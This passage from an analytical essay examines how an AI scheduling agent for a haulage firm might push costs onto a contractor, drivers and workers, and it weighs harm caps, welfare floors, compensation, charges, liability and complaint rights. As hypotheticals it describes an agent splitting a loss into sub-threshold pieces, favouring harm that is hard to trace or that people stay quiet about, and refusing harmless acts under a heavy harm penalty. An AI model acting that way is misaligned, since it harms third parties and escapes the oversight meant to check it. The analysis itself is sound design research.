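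In the test closest to cost-shifting, three agents walk to an exit and lose 1 per step. One of them owns a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 when someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener's losses no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 to build a fence, and the third agent has to take the longer path too. The acting agent gives the third agent's steps the same weight as its own, but at a weight of 10 each trespass counts as a loss of 200. Counting everyone therefore doesn't stop an agent from shifting costs onto third parties if it counts the protected party much more heavily.

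*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) mentions the generalised Gini function, a compromise between the sum and the worst-off that gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose the contractor, drivers and workers start equally well off, and the company weights the largest loss by 3, the next by 2 and the smallest by 1. The original price cut scores 3 × 50 + 2 × 30 + 20 = 230. If the contractor may not hand back the unloading, the score is 3 × 80 + 2 × 20 = 280. A plain sum gives 100 in both cases.

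In real groups, some people start out better off than others. If the contractor's owner is rich and the drivers are poor, a rule that favours whoever ends up worst off will protect the drivers even from modest losses, while a cap on losses sets the same limit for the owner and the drivers.

In most of these experiments, the others act only after the agent has finished. They also follow fixed policies, so nobody renegotiates. The agent needs to know what each of them values, on a common scale, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it would find out.

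#### What a floor costs everyone else

A floor under each person's welfare works much like a per-person cap. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied floors for AI models whose choices affect many people. They describe person n's preferences by a list of numbers, θₙ, and the model's behaviour by another list, ψ, which they call its impact. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the person's welfare, θₙ · ψ. A model that chooses at random gives everyone 0. Harm-bounded alignment means

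maximise total welfare subject to θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n,

where bₙ is that person's floor. It could be 0, so that nobody does worse than with a random model. It could also let each person lose up to a certain fraction of the most they could have gained, or it could be the highest level that everyone can reach at once.

They proved that maximising a weighted sum gives the same solution if people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. A floor therefore has the same effect as a set of caring coefficients, but the designer chooses the outcome to guarantee and the weights follow from the calculation.

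Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Some people did worse than they would have with a random model, both when the model maximised total welfare and when it was trained in the standard way on everyone's pooled feedback. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. The reduction came from a small number of people whose floors were binding, and everyone else would have done better if the model had left those people out. The results assume that a fixed set of 15 features captures what people care about.

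They also consider a constraint based on public spirit, in which people accept a personal loss if society gains enough. With γ now standing for a person's degree of public spirit, from 0 to 1, the condition is

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × social gain.

A driver would not accept the original price cut at any value of γ, because everyone together loses 20 and no social gain offsets the driver's loss.

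### Would such a rule forbid everything?

Almost every useful act leaves somebody worse off. When the agent reorganises the routes, the filling station loses its margin on the fuel saved, perhaps 2 a day. A rule that allowed no loss to anyone would forbid this real saving along with the price cut, leaving the agent to do nothing. Harm-bounded alignment has a similar limit. A floor of 0 for everyone is always possible, but in the worst case only a model that chooses at random achieves it.

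In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) develop a more radical version of this objection. Even a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore which child is born. People who exist only because of that drive will later cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. If reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to help, the lives saved don't make up for the deaths, and one should stay at home. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling magic dice that pay a dollar and either save a life or kill someone.

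They consider this conclusion absurd and use it against the common view that doing harm is worse than allowing it or failing to help. They think the most promising way to keep that view is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

The argument is also a problem for a harm penalty like the one Richens and colleagues proposed, if the penalty counts effects this remote. Suppose the dice are equally likely to kill one person and to save one. The average change in lives is 0, but the expected harm is half a death, because lives saved don't offset lives lost in the formula. An agent with a heavy harm penalty would refuse to roll the dice and, for the same reason, to drive to the supermarket.

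One could instead compare each person's expected welfare with and without the act. Effects that are as likely to help a person as to harm them would then cancel out. The drivers' loss of 50 would still count, because anyone who understands the haulage trade can predict that they would lose rather than gain.

MacAskill and Mogensen reject a defence of this kind. They describe a town that considers buying an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian if that saves more patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance may improve everyone's chances. They think buying it would still be wrong, but an agent that averaged first would approve the purchase. A designer therefore has to risk one mistake or the other. For an agent that plans haulage, averaging first seems safer, since it will mostly cause predictable losses of money and time.

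#### Ignoring small losses

The simplest reply to the objection is to ignore losses below some threshold, as both caps do. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, explains why a fixed threshold for the risk to each person fails. Making toast creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, and nobody has a right to stop it. But someone who picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping man plainly wrongs him, even though that risk may also fall below the threshold.

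Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand risk to his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people. If the threshold lies between the two, only the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

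1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

An agent with only a per-person limit would choose the river, just as it would split a price cut among many contractors. MacAskill and Mogensen add that no single probability can serve as the threshold for every harm, because a probability just small enough to ignore when one person might be killed is too large to ignore when a million might be.

Smith's own proposal is to consider how normal the harm would be, as well as how probable. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal toaster fire would need one, but a bullet in the firing chamber would not. By that standard, the unpaid unloading counts against the scheduling agent, since nobody would be puzzled if a haulage firm cut its services after losing 100 a day.

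Any threshold also has to apply to losses added up over time. Otherwise the agent could take the 100 in twenty amounts of 5, each below the threshold.

#### Consent and compensation

People can usually waive a protection, so a loss that someone freely accepts need not count. At the depot, this could excuse only the contractor's loss of 20, because nobody asked the drivers or workers. Requiring everyone's consent would bring back the original problem, because the filling station could then veto the new routes.

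A better rule would let the agent impose any loss it fully pays for. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often cite compensation as part of what justifies useful but risky activities. Reorganising the routes nets the company 20, so it could pay the filling station its 2 and keep 18. Squeezing the contractor nets 80 but costs other people 100, so paying them all back would leave the company 20 worse off than doing nothing. The rule would therefore allow the real saving and stop the price cut, without any cap.

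The company has to actually pay, and the money has to reach everyone who lost, not just the contractor. Some losses, such as a back injury, are also hard to compensate for with money.

#### Fair competition and rights

Another reply is to exempt losses of business to a better competitor, which most societies accept. If another haulage firm with newer lorries can do the work for 100 a day less, the old contractor's loss would not count. But the agent could use this exemption to hide harm. If it put the contract out to tender, the winner might charge 100 less because it pays its drivers less. To apply the exemption properly, the company would have to know whether the winner's lower price came from using fewer resources or from paying people less.

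A broader version uses rights rather than welfare as the baseline, so a loss counts only if the person was entitled to what they lost. The filling station has no right to the company's custom, so the new routes harm nobody in this sense. The workers presumably have a right not to work without pay, so their loss of 30 counts. The contractor has no right to its old price once the contract comes up for renewal. The drivers' loss of 50 counts only if the pay cut breaks their contracts or takes their pay below a legal minimum.

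This avoids paralysis, but at the depot it may ignore 70 of the 100. It would also give the agent a reason to shift costs onto whoever has the fewest rights, such as casual drivers with no guaranteed hours. Adding more rights would bring the paralysis back. Smith considers the view that every risk of harm infringes a right, so that making toast infringes the neighbours' rights but is still permissible. Critics call this the "cheapening of rights", because rights would mean little if a wish for toast could outweigh them.

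None of these replies is enough alone, but they work reasonably well together. The company could exempt losses it compensates in full and business lost to a more efficient rival, then apply both caps to all other losses. The new routes would then go ahead, and the agent could take at most 40 from the contractor.

### Charges, liability, duties of care and complaints

The company or a government could also use something other than a constraint. Each alternative requires different information, and an agent or its owner could shift the cost of each in a different way.

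#### Charging the agent

With a charge, the agent can do as much harm as it is willing to be charged for. Because costs are proportional here, the agent switches completely once the charge passes 0.6, so no charge would lead it to stop at 40.

A charge works only if every loss has a figure. Suppose the rate is 1 per dollar, but the company records only the contractor's and the workers' losses, which total 50. Squeezing then nets 30 after the charge, still more than the 20 from reorganising.

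It can be hard to estimate how much one person harms another, even with good data. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much including each person's preferences in a model helped or hurt every other person. They did this twice, using a random half of each person's choices each time. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for choices about kidney patients, where each person had made about 480 comparisons, but only 0.39 for the language-model answers and 0.08 for a set of trolley problems.

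A company that pays the charge in cash can pass it on as it would a tax, for instance by raising parcel prices or offering the contractor even less. If the charge only lowers the agent's score, nobody can pass it on, but nobody receives compensation either.

#### Liability of the owner

Liability applies after the harm has happened, so nobody has to predict it, but a court needs proof of the loss and its cause, which the drivers would struggle to provide. If the people who lost recover the full 100 with probability p, squeezing nets 80 − 100p on average, and an agent that takes its owner's liability into account will reorganise only if p is above 0.6. If only one claim in four succeeds, damages would have to exceed 240 to make the agent reorganise.

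The owner could shift liability by making the contractor promise to cover any claims, or by running the agent through a company with few assets. The agent might also prefer harm that is hard to trace, since lowering p protects its owner just as well as lowering the harm.

#### Duties of care toward intermediaries

A duty of care would require the company, before cutting the price, to take reasonable steps to ensure that its terms didn't push the contractor into harming others. It might have to ask how the contractor would make up the missing 100, and it could not offer a price below the cost of doing the work lawfully.

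This duty requires information about the contractor's costs and plans, which the contractor may prefer to keep private. The duty could also become a formality. The contractor might sign a promise that none of its drivers will lose pay, then give the work to a subcontractor whose drivers the promise doesn't cover. Answering the company's questions takes time, and a small contractor might recover that cost from its drivers too.

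#### A right to complain

A right to complain draws on knowledge the company lacks, because the workers know exactly how long they spend unloading lorries. But people can use this right only if they can find out whose agent caused their loss.

An agent that learned which plans led to complaints would have a reason to choose losses that people keep quiet about. It might prefer plans that harm temporary staff who fear losing their jobs, or that spread the loss so thinly that nobody complains. A worker who loses 50 cents a day probably won't fill in a form, but a union could complain about the whole 30. The company could also survey a random sample of drivers and workers every month, whether or not anyone had complained.
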